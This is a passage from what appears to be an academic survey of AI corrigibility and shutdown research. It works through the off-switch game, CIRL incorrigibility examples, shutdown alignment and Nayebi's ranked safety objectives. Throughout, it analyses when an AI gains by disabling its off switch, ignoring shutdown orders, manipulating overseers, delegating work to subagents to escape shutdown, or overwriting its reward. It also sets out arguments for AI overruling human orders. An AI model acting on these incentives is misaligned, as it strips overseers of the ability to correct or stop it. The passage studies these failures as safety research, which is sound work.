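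Here, truthfulness and access to the switch partly replace vigilance, and low impact replaces caution. Truthfulness covers cases that Carey and Everitt's conditions miss, such as the chatbot that frightens users with false warnings. But the strict ordering creates its own risk, because if every bit of impact counts against the agent and the task comes last, the agent should give up any amount of useful work to avoid a slightly larger impact. Designers can avoid recreating the idle machine only if the low-impact function treats the effects of ordinary work as acceptable, so they would again have to decide which effects those are.

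### What counts as shutting down

The obedience requirement doesn't refer to human values, but the agent needs to understand what shutdown is. Pulling the plug is enough to shut down a simple machine. For advanced systems, Carey and Everitt note that switching off the system could be dangerous if it controls an electricity network, or ineffective if it has outsourced its work to other agents. Ideally, they say, the system would stop influencing the world and responsibly return control to the user.

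These two aims conflict, as they did with the half-finished building in the 2015 paper, because a proper handover takes time. An agent that wanted more time could claim that whatever it was doing was part of the handover. A time limit would prevent endless delay, but designers would have to set different limits for a chatbot and for an agent that runs a power grid.

The choice of what counts as shutdown also affects whether an agent satisfies caution. If shutdown means cutting the power, the network controller fails the condition however well it behaves, because people depend on electricity. It can pass if shutdown means transferring control to human operators, provided it keeps their equipment working and their skills up to date. Caution thus gives designers a reason to prepare for the handover.

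The condition S = 0 requires the agent and all its subagents to be off, so designers have to decide what counts as a subagent. A copy of the program running on another server presumably does. It is less clear whether the term covers a scheduled script, another company's AI that the agent has hired, or a person it has paid to continue the work.

If the boundary is too narrow, an agent can delegate all of its work, shut down on request, and count as obedient even though the delegated work continues. But if it is too wide, useful agents will rarely qualify, because any action an agent has taken, such as sending an email, could continue to influence the world after the agent is off.

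Even with a clear boundary, obedience becomes harder to achieve as the number of helpers grows. If each helper independently stops on command with probability 0.99, a system with one helper shuts down completely 99% of the time, but a system with a hundred does so only about 37% of the time (0.99^100). Constrained optimisation rules out both systems because it requires a probability of 1. Unless the helpers are completely reliable, an agent under this constraint has to do the work alone or leave it undone.

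## Agents that make correction unnecessary

Carey and Everitt's conditions assume that an overseer is present to request shutdown. On a rival view, serving people's interests matters more than following their instructions, and an agent that knows those interests needn't wait for correction. On that view, an agent that ignores its overseer but stops at the right times on its own judgement is close to ideal, although definitions of corrigibility are supposed to exclude such degenerate agents.

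### The off-switch game

The formal starting point for the rival view is *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which describes a simple game between a human and a robot. The robot aims to maximise the human's utility but isn't told what that utility is. It moves first, and can take an action without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

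Suppose the action is worth +4 or −2 to the human with equal probability, and switching the robot off is worth 0. The human knows the action's true value, but the robot doesn't.

- **Acting at once** gives 1/2 × 4 + 1/2 × (−2) = 1.
- **Switching off** gives 0.
- **Deferring** to a perfectly rational human gives 1/2 × 4 + 1/2 × 0 = 2, because the human allows the action only when it is good.

The robot does best by leaving its off switch alone. Nobody has to compensate it for being shut down, as utility indifference would, and it has no reason to seek shutdown either. For any distribution of the action's value U_a, the gain from deferring to a rational human, compared with the better of the other two options, is

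Δ = min{ E[U_a | U_a > 0] · P(U_a > 0), E[−U_a | U_a < 0] · P(U_a < 0) }.

In the example, deferring is worth 4 × 1/2 = 2 more than switching off and 2 × 1/2 = 1 more than acting at once, so Δ = 1. Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

All of this depends on the human's choice giving the robot information. If lightning disabled the robot half the time regardless of what it was about to do, waiting for the lightning would be worth only 1/2 × 1 = 1/2, and the robot would do better to act at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues want the robot to treat shutdown by a person differently from a lightning strike, and the robot does so because people switch it off for a reason.

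*The Off-Switch Game* also covers humans who make mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the analysis to arbitrary beliefs and kinds of irrationality, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

### Why knowledge removes the reason to defer

If an action is worth +4 with probability p and −2 otherwise, acting at once has an expected value of 6p − 2, and deferring to a rational human has an expected value of 4p. When p is at least 1/3, the agent therefore gains 2(1 − p) by deferring.

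| Probability that the action is good | Act at once | Defer | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.99 | 3.94 | 3.96 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

A robot that knows the action is good gains nothing by asking. If asking takes time worth 0.1, the robot stops asking once it is more than 95% sure. If the human presses the switch by mistake in one good case out of a hundred, a fully informed robot loses 0.04 by deferring, so it does better to bypass the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when a robot is certain of the action's value, deferring is one of its best options only if the human is rational.

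Supporters of the rival view can accept this result, because they want the robot to learn what people value and think correction is unnecessary once it has. *The Off-Switch Game* gives a partial reply in a footnote. Even a robot that knew the human's utility function exactly could lack some fact that the human has. For example, a medical robot might know how much its patient values health and comfort but not that the patient is allergic to the drug it is about to give. Correction is therefore unnecessary only if the robot knows the person's values and also knows at least as much as the person about whatever bears on the decision.

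### Fully updated deference

Arbital lists a related objection, the "problem of fully updated deference", among the difficulties of corrigibility. According to this objection, uncertainty about values won't stop an AI from preventing people from using its off switch, because the AI defers only while it expects to learn something by deferring.

This can happen even if the agent remains uncertain. Suppose it has learned everything relevant that its overseer knows and still gives the action only a 90% chance of being good. Acting then has an expected value of 3.4. The overseer might still switch the agent off one time in ten, for reasons that provide no more information about the action than a lightning strike would. Leaving the switch alone then has an expected value of 0.9 × 3.4 = 3.06, so the agent gains by disabling the switch.

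The agent could also get the information without deferring, by questioning people, reading what they have written, or studying them closely enough to predict when they would press the switch. Arbital describes a corrigible agent as one that would let its programmers correct it, rather than work out how they would best do so and make the correction itself. On the rival view, an agent that could reliably correct itself should do so, since people would get the same improvement sooner.

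Whether this is dangerous depends on how accurate the agent's final estimate of people's values is. If the estimate is correct, the agent resists only mistaken shutdowns. But if the way it learned was flawed, it may still be wrong after using all the evidence, and it would then be unable to recognise its overseer's good reason for trying to stop it.

### Errors that learning doesn't repair

Ryan Carey, who later defined shutdown instructability with Everitt, examines the possible effects of such a flaw in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017). Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the general framework behind the off-switch game. In this framework, an AI has to help a human while learning the human's goals from the human's behavior.

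In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1 to the human and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The AI has to infer θ from the human's recommendations. In 10% of cases, a programming error has reversed a sign, so the AI calculates the value of the risky action as 2 + 52θ. If θ is 1, the risky action is worth −50 to the human, but the faulty AI calculates its value as 54.

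The faulty AI takes the risky action whatever the human recommends. In 5% of cases, the AI is faulty and θ = 1, which lowers the average value to the human by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2 to the human, so the average is negative whatever strategy the human follows. Learning doesn't help, because the surer the AI becomes that θ = 1, the more it expects to gain from the harmful action.

Carey then gives the human a chance to order a shutdown after the AI has started down the risky path. The faulty AI ignores the order, since it values shutdown at 0 and continuing at 54. He considers several remedies:

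- If programmers hard-code the AI to obey a shutdown order, the human can recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the AI does something else. This is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.
- If the hard-coded AI can take a route on which the shutdown button doesn't work, the faulty version takes it, and the human's average is negative again.
- If programmers add a large reward for shutting down, the AI becomes a shutdown-seeker even when its reward function is otherwise correct, and the human gets 0.
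- If programmers use a simple form of utility indifference, a trivial benefit from avoiding the button is enough to draw the AI away from it.

These failures come from a wrong reward function, but Carey says that a wrong prior (the AI's beliefs before it sees any evidence) would cause the same problems with trivial changes to the example. In the off-switch game, suppose the robot's prior gives no probability to the action being worth −2. Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero, so when the human reaches for the switch, the robot can only conclude that the human has made a mistake. If the action is worth −2, the robot goes ahead and the human loses 2.

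Carey objects that a shutdown button is meant for cases where everything else has failed. The theorems about deference assume that the AI draws the right conclusions from its evidence, so they don't cover an AI with a serious error in its prior or reward function. To be safe through uncertainty alone, an AI would have to be uncertain about everything that might matter, and nobody can compute with all possible worlds and values. Carey prefers an AI that follows shutdown commands as long as one small, verified part of it works. His own example of an AI that avoids the button shows that this part would have to cover more than the response to the command.

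### Stopping without being told

Carey and Everitt gave the rival view a definition of its own. A policy is *shutdown aligned* if the agent shuts down whenever the human's interests require it, whether or not anyone told it to. In symbols, for every observation o that the overseer might make,

if E^π[U | o] < E^π[U_{S=0} | o], then P^π(S = 0 | o) = 1.

Shutdown alignment starts from the same comparison as the vigilance condition, but requires the system to be off rather than the human to request shutdown. A cautious policy that is shutdown aligned is beneficial, by the same proof as before without the steps about requests. Every shutdown instructable policy is also shutdown aligned, but the reverse isn't true.

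Their chatbot example shows the difference. The probability that the user wants to talk is 1/2. A conversation is worth +1 if the user wants it and −1 if not (the earlier examples used −3), and shutdown is worth 0. As before, an unmanipulated user asks the bot to stop exactly when the conversation is unwelcome. Here, manipulation reverses the request, so a manipulated user asks it to stop exactly when the conversation is welcome.

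| Policy | User wants to talk | User wants to stop | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect and obey | no request, bot runs: +1 | request, bot stops: 0 | 1/2 |
| Manipulate and do the opposite | request, bot runs: +1 | no request, bot stops: 0 | 1/2 |
| Manipulate and obey | request, bot stops: 0 | no request, bot runs: −1 | −1/2 |
| Respect and do the opposite | no request, bot stops: 0 | request, bot runs: −1 | −1/2 |

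One bot manipulates the user and does the opposite of what it is told, yet it runs and stops when it should. It is shutdown aligned, and its user gets the same outcome as the respectful bot's user. But it isn't obedient, because it continues when asked to stop. As the bottom two rows show, manipulation and disobedience each do harm alone. They cancel out here only because the bot knows exactly how it has distorted the request.

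Carey and Everitt prove that a CIRL agent is shutdown aligned under four assumptions. The agent must know the human's preferences from what it has observed, control whether it shuts down, and have seen everything the human saw apart from the preferences themselves. The human must never request an unnecessary shutdown.

The assumption about preferences is hard to meet by watching people. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that an observer can remain uncertain of a person's goal even when the person is perfectly rational, if every best action for the real goal is also a best action for another goal. For example, the real goal might have one best action and the other goal two, including that one. An observer that starts out thinking the two goals equally likely, and assumes that people choose at random between equally good actions, will be 1/2 ÷ (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3 sure of the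 real goal after seeing the action. If both goals have exactly the same best actions, the observer stays at 1/2 however long it watches. An agent in this position still has something to learn by asking, provided that its list of possible goals includes the right ones.

### When alignment requires obedience

Carey and Everitt's Theorem 10 describes circumstances in which an agent can be shutdown aligned only by letting people give accurate instructions and then following them. More precisely, a shutdown aligned policy is weakly shutdown instructable (the version that requires obedience only to requests that occur) if four conditions hold:

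1. The agent does not shut down indiscriminately, so P^π(S = 0) ≠ 1.
2. Its second action, D2, determines whether it shuts down.
3. It is uncertain about the human's values. If the overseer might request shutdown, or might fail to request one that is needed, the agent can't rule out that shutdown is the better option.
4. It is cautious.

The proof starts from the case where the agent ignores some request or its overseer sometimes isn't vigilant. By the uncertainty condition, no observation can then make the agent sure that the human doesn't need it to be off. So if the agent ever runs, there is some chance that it runs when it should be off, which means it isn't shutdown aligned.

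This argument fails for an agent that always shuts down, because such an agent never runs at the wrong time. It is shutdown aligned even if it can't hear its overseer or has lied to them, so shutdown alignment gives it no reason to listen or tell the truth. Carey and Everitt's proof therefore has to exclude indiscriminate shutdown. A cautious idle agent already counts as shutdown instructable, so the theorem's conclusion would hold for it anyway.

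The theorem doesn't cover the two successful chatbots because neither meets its uncertainty condition. The manipulative bot can work out the user's wishes from the distorted request, so it has no doubt that would force it to obey. The respectful bot is excluded because the formula is so strict. If there is any chance of a request, the formula requires the agent to be uncertain after *everything* it might observe, but a respectful bot whose reliable user hasn't asked it to stop has no doubt that the user wants to talk. Taken literally, the formula covers only agents that nobody ever asks to stop, because if a request were possible, the proof would rule the agent out as misaligned.

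Carey and Everitt's description in words suggests a weaker condition, under which the agent must be in doubt only when the human requests a shutdown or fails to request a needed one. This condition still supports the part of the theorem that matters most for the rival view, which is that the agent must stop if someone asks it to and it can't rule out that stopping is better.

A shutdown aligned agent must shut down even if it has only slight doubt that running is good for the human. Suppose running is worth +4 to the human with probability 0.99 and −2 with probability 0.01. An agent that maximises the human's expected utility will run, since running is worth 3.94 on average. But if the overseer can see which case is real, shutdown alignment requires the agent to be off in every bad case, and an agent that can't tell the cases apart can ensure this only by shutting down. A CIRL agent maximises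 the human's expected utility, so it can be highly beneficial on average without being shutdown aligned.

### People who change their minds

A person may also change what they want after the agent has learned their preferences. In 2020, Alexander Turner proposed *non-obstruction* as an underlying reason to want corrigible systems. An agent is non-obstructive if the human does at least as well with it running as with it shut down, and would still do so if their goals were different. Michael Dennis suggested in reply that corrigibility might be the only way to achieve non-obstruction.

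Carey and Everitt give a formal test for each idea. A policy *weakly outperforms shutdown* if E^π[U] ≥ E^π[U_{S=0}]. To check for non-obstruction, they take a list of alternative utility functions for the human, each paired with a change in the human's behaviour, since someone who starts to enjoy the chatbot will probably stop asking it to shut down. The policy is non-obstructive with respect to the list if it weakly outperforms shutdown in every case.

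The inequality is not strict, so an agent that is always off satisfies it. Its policy gives the human the same result as a forced shutdown, whatever the human's goals are. A strict inequality would exclude this agent, but it would also make the main theorem about non-obstruction false, because the agent is obedient and its overseer counts as vigilant.

That theorem, Theorem 14, covers only changes that *preserve vigilance*. A change preserves vigilance if it never makes an overseer fail to request a needed shutdown in a situation where the overseer was vigilant before. Under the theorem, a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every such change.

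One direction of the theorem follows from the earlier proof about benefit. Changing what people want, or when they ask for shutdown, doesn't change what the agent would do if it received a request, so the agent remains obedient. The theorem covers only changes that preserve vigilance. With both obedience and vigilance, the human does at least as well as under shutdown, whatever the new goals are.

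For the other direction, Carey and Everitt take an agent that lacks one of the two properties and construct a change of goals that makes the lapse as harmful as they like. Suppose the agent is worth 5 on average but would ignore a shutdown request in a situation that arises 1% of the time. The human normally makes no request in that situation, so the construction changes the human to one who does, and who loses 10,000 if the agent ignores it. The human then loses 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 on average from the disobedience. If everything else the agent does is still worth 5, the human gets −95, while shutdown is still worth 0. For a failure of vigilance, they add a similar penalty for running when the human should have requested shutdown but didn't.

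The manipulative chatbot fails the test if the user no longer cares about the conversation and only wants the bot to follow instructions, but makes requests in the same way as before. Carey and Everitt report that the bot is then worth −1 to the user, while shutdown is worth 0. They don't state the payoffs, but +1 for each instruction the bot follows and −1 for each one it doesn't would give these values. The bot always does the opposite of what the user asks, so it scores −1. A forced shutdown matches the request half the time, so it scores 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × (−1) = 0. The respectful bot follows every instruction and scores +1.

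This partly confirms Dennis's suggestion, but non-obstruction is weaker than shutdown instructability because it does not require caution. The AI that made itself indispensable to a town's water supply satisfies non-obstruction, since the townspeople are better off with it running than shut down. The test compares running the agent with stopping it now, after it has dismantled the manual controls, rather than with never having built it.

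The equivalence also depends on how many changes the test allows. Few people will ever lose 10,000 because a chatbot ignored a request they had no other reason to make. If the test used a shorter list of plausible changes, an agent that occasionally disobeys might pass, and so might a shutdown aligned one. Carey and Everitt accept that some other restriction might make shutdown aligned agents non-obstructive, but they reply that a shutdown instructable agent would pass under the same restriction because it is also shutdown aligned.

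### Manipulation based on the wrong model

An agent that manipulates people and then corrects for the distortion has to know how the manipulation affects them. Carey and Everitt's Example 26 shows what happens if the agent is wrong about this. The human is equally likely to prefer option 0, 1 or 2, and the agent has to choose the option the human prefers. An honest agent leaves the human alone, hears an accurate report and follows it. A manipulative agent distorts the report and then tries to undo the distortion.

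In one model of the human, manipulation raises the reported number by one, with 2 becoming 0. The agent recovers the true preference by adding two to the report, again counting round from 2 to 0. In the other model, the agent has to add one instead. This works if manipulation raises the report by two, as the caption's reference to a different distortion suggests. (The text says that the human in this model always reports accurately, but adding one to an accurate report would always give the wrong option.)

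The numbers are correct if action 0 means shutdown and is always worth 0, and each of the other two actions is worth +1 when it matches the preference and −1 when it doesn't. The table shows a manipulative agent that believes the first model and adds two to whatever it hears.

| True preference | Action if its model is right | Utility | Action if the other model is right | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
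| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | +1 | 2 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 2/3 | | −2/3 |

An agent that believes the second model and adds one gets the same two averages. The honest agent gets 2/3 whichever model is right, and an agent that is switched off gets 0. A wrong belief about how people respond to manipulation can therefore make a helpful agent worse than no agent.

Carey and Everitt write that the CIRL agent will manipulate the human in whichever way suits the model it thinks more probable. That can't follow from these payoffs alone, because manipulation at best equals honesty. They value the manipulative policy at slightly more than 2/3 when the agent's model is right, which implies some small extra benefit b from manipulation. An agent with confidence q in its model then expects (2q − 1) × 2/3 + b from manipulating, which is more than the 2/3 it expects from honesty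 only if b is greater than 4/3 × (1 − q). The benefit would have to exceed 0.13 at 90% confidence and 0.013 at 99%. An agent that only leans towards one model will therefore be honest unless the benefit of manipulation is large. The example is a warning about agents that are overconfident about people, much as Carey's earlier examples concern agents that don't suspect their reward function is wrong.

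### The case for acting unasked

The main argument for the rival view is that supervision takes a lot of time and effort. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that shutdown instructability requires constant supervision, which may be impractical in some settings. They contrast shutdown instructability with proposals for AI that acts on its overseer's values without waiting for explicit instructions, as a trustee looks after a client's affairs.

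Suppose an agent in the off-switch game makes 1,000 decisions a day, each worth +4 with probability 0.99 and −2 otherwise, and asking about one takes time worth 0.1. Asking about all of them takes time worth 100 a day and prevents losses of only 1,000 × 0.01 × 2 = 20, so people would be better off with an agent that acted without asking. If a bad decision were worth −1,000 instead of −2, asking would prevent losses of 10,000 a day and be worthwhile.

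But an agent that decides for itself when to ask will use its own estimates in this calculation. If it estimates that 1% of its decisions are bad when the true figure is 10%, it will calculate a gain of 0.02 from asking about each one. That is less than the 0.1 lost by asking, so it won't ask, even though the true gain would have been 0.2. Carey's faulty AI would see no reason to ask even about a decision that leaves its user worse off by 50.

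Supporters of the rival view can also object to the test that the manipulative chatbot fails. They want an agent that serves people's interests, and if a user came to care only about being obeyed, an agent that kept learning would notice and start to obey. The chatbot fails because its policy stays fixed after the user changes. This reply is fair for an agent that does notice the change, but the manipulative chatbot would have to learn about it from reports it has distorted. The respectful chatbot follows the user's instructions under the new goal without having to notice the change.

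An obedient agent can offer many of the benefits claimed for the rival view. Shutdown instructability doesn't require an agent to seek approval for each action. The agent can work unprompted while things go well, provided that its overseer would request shutdown when needed and that it would then stop. It can also stop on its own when it sees that continuing would do harm. Carey and Everitt say in a footnote that designers might still want shutdown instructability, for the sake of non-obstruction, even if they knew the human's utility function. An obedient agent can't continue after someone tells it to stop, but continuing would help people only when the agent is right and the person is wrong.

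## Agents that obey mistaken or harmful instructions

An obedient agent stops whenever its overseer tells it to, even if the overseer is wrong. Obedience does more damage when the overseer approves something harmful, because the agent then does it. Researchers disagree about whether this counts as a safety failure.

One view is that obedience is the safety property and harm from bad instructions is a separate problem, because an agent that does harm when someone approves it has left the decision with people, who can decide differently next time. The opposing view is that an agent that carries out harm on request is not safe, because people want safe agents so that nobody gets hurt. Carey and Everitt are closer to the second view, since they count a shutdown problem as solved only if the human's expected utility is not negative. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, by the computer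 scientist Aran Nayebi, starts from the first view and describes corrigibility as an "amoral" target, which requires only that a system remain open to correction.

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) argues that an agent's good results are poor evidence that people could still change course later. An agent that sincerely pursues human welfare has no reason to wipe people out. But if it regards its goal as settled, it may still gain by making sure that nobody ever overrules it, and it can often do that without hurting anyone. Suppose ten people in a population of a million can overrule the agent, and the agent adds up everybody's welfare. Any harm it does those ten by manipulating them affects only a hundred-thousandth of the people it counts. Clark grants that the argument doesn't cover an agent that expects oversight to correct its mistakes.

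### Five objectives in order of priority

Nayebi uses a version of the off-switch game in which the human and the agent may see different things and the agent can send the human a message. If the agent waits for approval, the human answers ON or OFF. The agent has five objectives:

1. **Deference.** It scores +1 for waiting and −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off.
2. **Switch access.** It loses up to 1 if its move changes the chance that the off switch works.
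3. **Truthfulness.** It scores +1 if every sentence it utters is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. **Low impact.** It loses up to 1 if its move changes how achievable a range of other goals would be.
5. **The task.** It receives the ordinary value of the outcome, which lies between −B and B.

The agent maximises α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅, where the weights α are far enough apart that success on a lower objective can't make up for failure on a higher one. If B is 1 and the impact penalty is always 0 or 1, the weights 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 satisfy the conditions. An agent that acts without approval and does everything else perfectly then gets −7 + 0 + 4 + 0 + 1 = −2. An agent that waits, lies, has the greatest possible impact and fails completely at its task gets 7 + 0 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1, so waiting still scores higher.

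Nayebi separates the objectives because an agent that maximises one ordinary reward will trade safety for reward. He proves this for a class of environments in which the agent can, among other things, overwrite its reward with a constant larger than any reward it could earn otherwise. An agent that maximises the reward will therefore overwrite it. He also proves that, with the five objectives, the best policy in a single round always waits, never lies, leaves the switch working and keeps its impact to a minimum, and only then pursues the task.

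The ranking excludes some degenerate agents. An agent that switches itself off fails at deference, and one that lies to provoke a shutdown fails at truthfulness. But the deference score doesn't depend on what the agent proposes, so a harmful proposal scores as high as a good one.

### Corrigible without being beneficial

Nayebi's Proposition 2 is that corrigibility and net benefit are logically independent, so an agent can have either without the other. Suppose an action is worth −1 to the human and stopping is worth 0. The agent proposes the action, tells no lies and waits for the overseer's answer. The overseer clicks ON without reading the proposal, the agent acts, and the human loses 1. The agent would have stopped if the overseer had clicked OFF, so it did everything corrigibility requires.

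Nayebi proves the proposition with different numbers. The action is worth −2, stopping is worth −1, and the overseer always answers ON, so the human gets −2. This example proves the proposition but combines two problems. The overseer isn't vigilant (they don't stop the agent when stopping would be better), and the shutdown itself leaves the human below the neutral level, so caution fails too.

| Value of acting | Value of stopping | Result if the overseer always approves | Result if the overseer is vigilant |
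|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | −10 | −1 | −1 |

The first row uses the payoffs from the proof, and a vigilant overseer would only halve the loss. Carelessness explains the whole loss only in the second row. In the third row, as with the AI that had taken over a town's water supply, vigilance doesn't help at all.

The agent in these examples can understand what people want. Its task objective is the human's utility, which in the first two rows is higher if it stops than if it acts. But it can stop on its own initiative only by switching itself off, which lowers its deference score by 14 points with the weights above (from +7 to −7). That loss is greater than anything it could gain on the task by stopping.

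For the other half of the proposition, Nayebi describes an agent that disables its off switch and immediately does something slightly good. The human benefits but has lost control. This agent would count as safe if safety were defined only by results, while the agent that did harm with approval would count as safe if only obedience mattered.

### Restoring the benefit by assumption

Proposition 3 adds two assumptions, that the overseer is vigilant and that immediate shutdown is worth at least 0 on average. Under these assumptions, the human's expected utility is also at least 0. An agent with the five objectives always waits and tells the truth, so it is obedient. Obedience and the two assumptions together make the agent shutdown instructable, so Carey and Everitt's result about benefit applies.

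Carey and Everitt require the agent to ensure that the human is vigilant, whereas Nayebi treats vigilance as an assumption about the human. His agent counts as corrigible even if its overseer approves everything. In that case the guarantee of benefit no longer holds, even though the agent has done nothing wrong.

The proposition also measures benefit by the agent's own task objective. If a company's agent is tasked with sales, and the overseer stops it whenever stopping would be better for sales, the theorem guarantees that sales won't suffer on average, but guarantees nothing about the customers. Nayebi criticised Carey and Everitt for relying on the human's true utility, but his own result about benefit needs a task objective that matches that utility.

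Designers would have to train the five objectives into a system, and training is inexact. Nayebi proves that, in one round, the probability of an unapproved action, a lie or an avoidable impact is at most C × ε, where ε combines the errors in the learned objectives and in the agent's planning. The constant C depends on the gaps between the weights, and is 7/3 for weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1. With those weights, if ε is 0.03, the probability of a failure is at most 7%.

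His bound for many rounds is much weaker because the multiplier on the error grows with every round. If each round counts a quarter as much to the agent as the one before, the multiplier for ten rounds includes a factor of about 350,000. The condition for net benefit is even harder to meet because every round without a failure must be worth at least B to the human, which is the most that any round can be worth. Even then, the formula allows no error, so the multi-round guarantee of benefit, unlike the one-round theorem, does not apply to imperfect agents.

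### An agent that tells no lies because it says nothing

The truthfulness objective gives an agent +1 if every sentence it utters is true, so an agent that says nothing also gets +1. Nayebi relies on this when he proves that his agent never lies, since he allows an empty message to replace a false one. But in the second half of Proposition 2, he treats truthfulness as a duty to inform rather than just a ban on lying, and counts a silent agent as violating a requirement because it provides no truthful information. His conclusion there still holds because that agent also disables its switch.

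Nayebi acknowledges that a true message can leave out something crucial, and he relies on the low-impact objective to deal with this. The 2026 version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* explains that low impact blocks true but misleading statements that lead towards irreversible outcomes. This doesn't cover harms that people could undo, such as an overcharge that a billing agent proposes without mentioning the correct price.

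Low impact could even discourage a helpful warning. In the 2026 version, Nayebi describes one part of it as a penalty for any change the agent causes in the probability that someone presses OFF. Such a penalty would count an honest warning against the agent if it persuaded the overseer to stop the agent. His formula wouldn't necessarily do this, because it uses the highest probability of shutdown that any behaviour by the people and machines around the agent could produce, and a warning needn't change that maximum.

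The agent's best reason to speak comes from its lowest-ranked objective. When several true messages do equally well on the four higher-ranked objectives, the agent sends the one that leads to the highest expected task value. If the action is worth −1, stopping is worth 0, and the overseer would heed a warning, giving one raises the task value from −1 to 0, so the agent does.

This works as long as the task objective is correct. If a mistake in the objective makes the harmful action look worth +1 to the agent, a warning would lower the agent's score from 1 to 0, while silence would keep it at 1. The agent therefore has a reason to keep quiet when its objective is wrong, which is when the overseer most needs to know. To prevent this, designers would have to rank a duty to inform above the task and specify which facts matter to an overseer's decision.

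### When a robot should overrule a mistaken order

If overseers make mistakes, a robot that knows what they want might do better by ignoring some orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines this in a model where a human repeatedly orders a robot to take an action and the robot decides whether to obey. The human and the robot have the same aims, but only the human knows the preferences that determine how good each action is, so the robot has to infer them from the orders.

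The human is "noisily rational" and gives better orders more often than worse ones. The probability of ordering an action with value Q is proportional to exp(Q/β), where a larger β means a more erratic human. For two actions worth 4 and 0, the formula gives these results:

| β | Share of orders that are right | Average value from obeying | Gain if the robot knows the preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
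| 1 | 98.2% | 3.93 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 3.52 | 0.48 |
| 8 | 62.2% | 2.49 | 1.51 |

Milli and colleagues use the term "autonomy advantage" for the extra value a robot produces compared with one that follows every order. A robot can have this advantage only if it sometimes disobeys. They prove that the best possible robot never does worse on average than an obedient one, and that it obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational.

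In their simulations, β was 2 and the robot chose among 10 actions that differed in 10 features, the aspects of an action the human might care about. The robot inferred the preferences that made the orders it had received most probable. It earned more than a blindly obedient robot. As it saw more orders, its advantage grew towards the maximum and it obeyed less often, until it followed an order only when that order was the best one. With more erratic humans, its advantage was eventually larger, but it took longer to learn because each order gave it less information about their preferences.

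All this assumes that the robot has the right model of the human. If its list of features leaves out something the human cares about, it obeys less than it should and may do worse than a blindly obedient robot. Milli and colleagues give an example with three actions that score (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) on two features. The third action is best if the human likes those features on balance, and the first is best if the human dislikes them, so the middle action is never better than both of the others. A robot that knows only these two features will therefore treat an order to take the middle action as a mistake.

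The middle action could be "stop". For example, a vehicle's two features might give driving forward a score of (1, 1), reversing (−1, −1) and standing still (0, 0). Its owner orders it to stop because a child is in the road, but its features don't include children. No preference over those features would explain the order, so the vehicle keeps moving. A robot that is good at spotting human error in ordinary orders can therefore be especially bad at recognising when an order to stop is justified.

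Errors in the other direction do less harm. A robot whose model includes extra, irrelevant features obeys more often and still earns more than a blindly obedient one. A robot that acts on the human preferences it considers most probable also takes the same actions if it misjudges how erratic the human is. Such a robot should nearly always follow its first order, so if it is about to refuse that order, it can infer that its list of features is incomplete and obey more. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that designers should err on the side of obedience while the models are imperfect. They do not say when the models would be good enough.

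### When each side knows something the other doesn't

A careful, rational overseer can also give a bad instruction. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies a rational human and an AI with the same goal but different information. In its main example, a person wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0.

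| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, a person with version 1.0 should refuse, because the code is worth −1 to her on average. A person with version 2.0 should approve, because it is worth 2 on average. Always asking therefore has an expected value of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The AI does better by running legacy code without asking and asking only about modern code. That policy has an expected value of (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. In this game a helpful AI has a reason to bypass a perfectly rational person, because her refusal is sometimes mistaken.

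The AI can always defer without loss if its information adds nothing to the human's, and it never needs to defer if the human's information adds nothing to its own. Garber and colleagues show that between these extremes, a better-informed human or a less-informed AI can make deference less attractive. In a variation on their example, suppose the person doesn't know her version either. Running the code is worth 1/2 on average, so she approves every request, and the AI can ask every time without loss. Once she learns her version, she starts refusing on 1.0, which also blocks the legacy code that would have worked. The AI then does better to run legacy code without asking.

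More information never lowers the best value the two can achieve together, but it can make the AI defer less often. So can limited communication. Full communication solves the problem because the AI can tell the person which code it has and leave the decision to her. She then runs the code exactly when it is compatible. In this example, that gives an expected value of (3 + 5)/4 = 2, which is higher than the 7/4 from letting the AI disobey and act alone.

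An agent with Nayebi's objectives always waits in this game, whatever either side knows, because deference outranks the task. It earns 1 if it stays silent and 2 if it describes the code, so its task objective, if correct, gives it a reason to speak. If it has no way to describe the code, it loses 3/4 by obeying, compared with the best plan. Supporters of obedience can accept that loss in exchange for an agent that doesn't bypass people whenever it thinks they lack a fact.

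### Why uncertainty may not produce deference

In the off-switch game, an agent has a reason to obey because the human's answer is informative. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) argues that this reason depends on strong assumptions, even granting that an AI follows a rule for making decisions. One assumption is that the agent learns from the answer what the human really wants.

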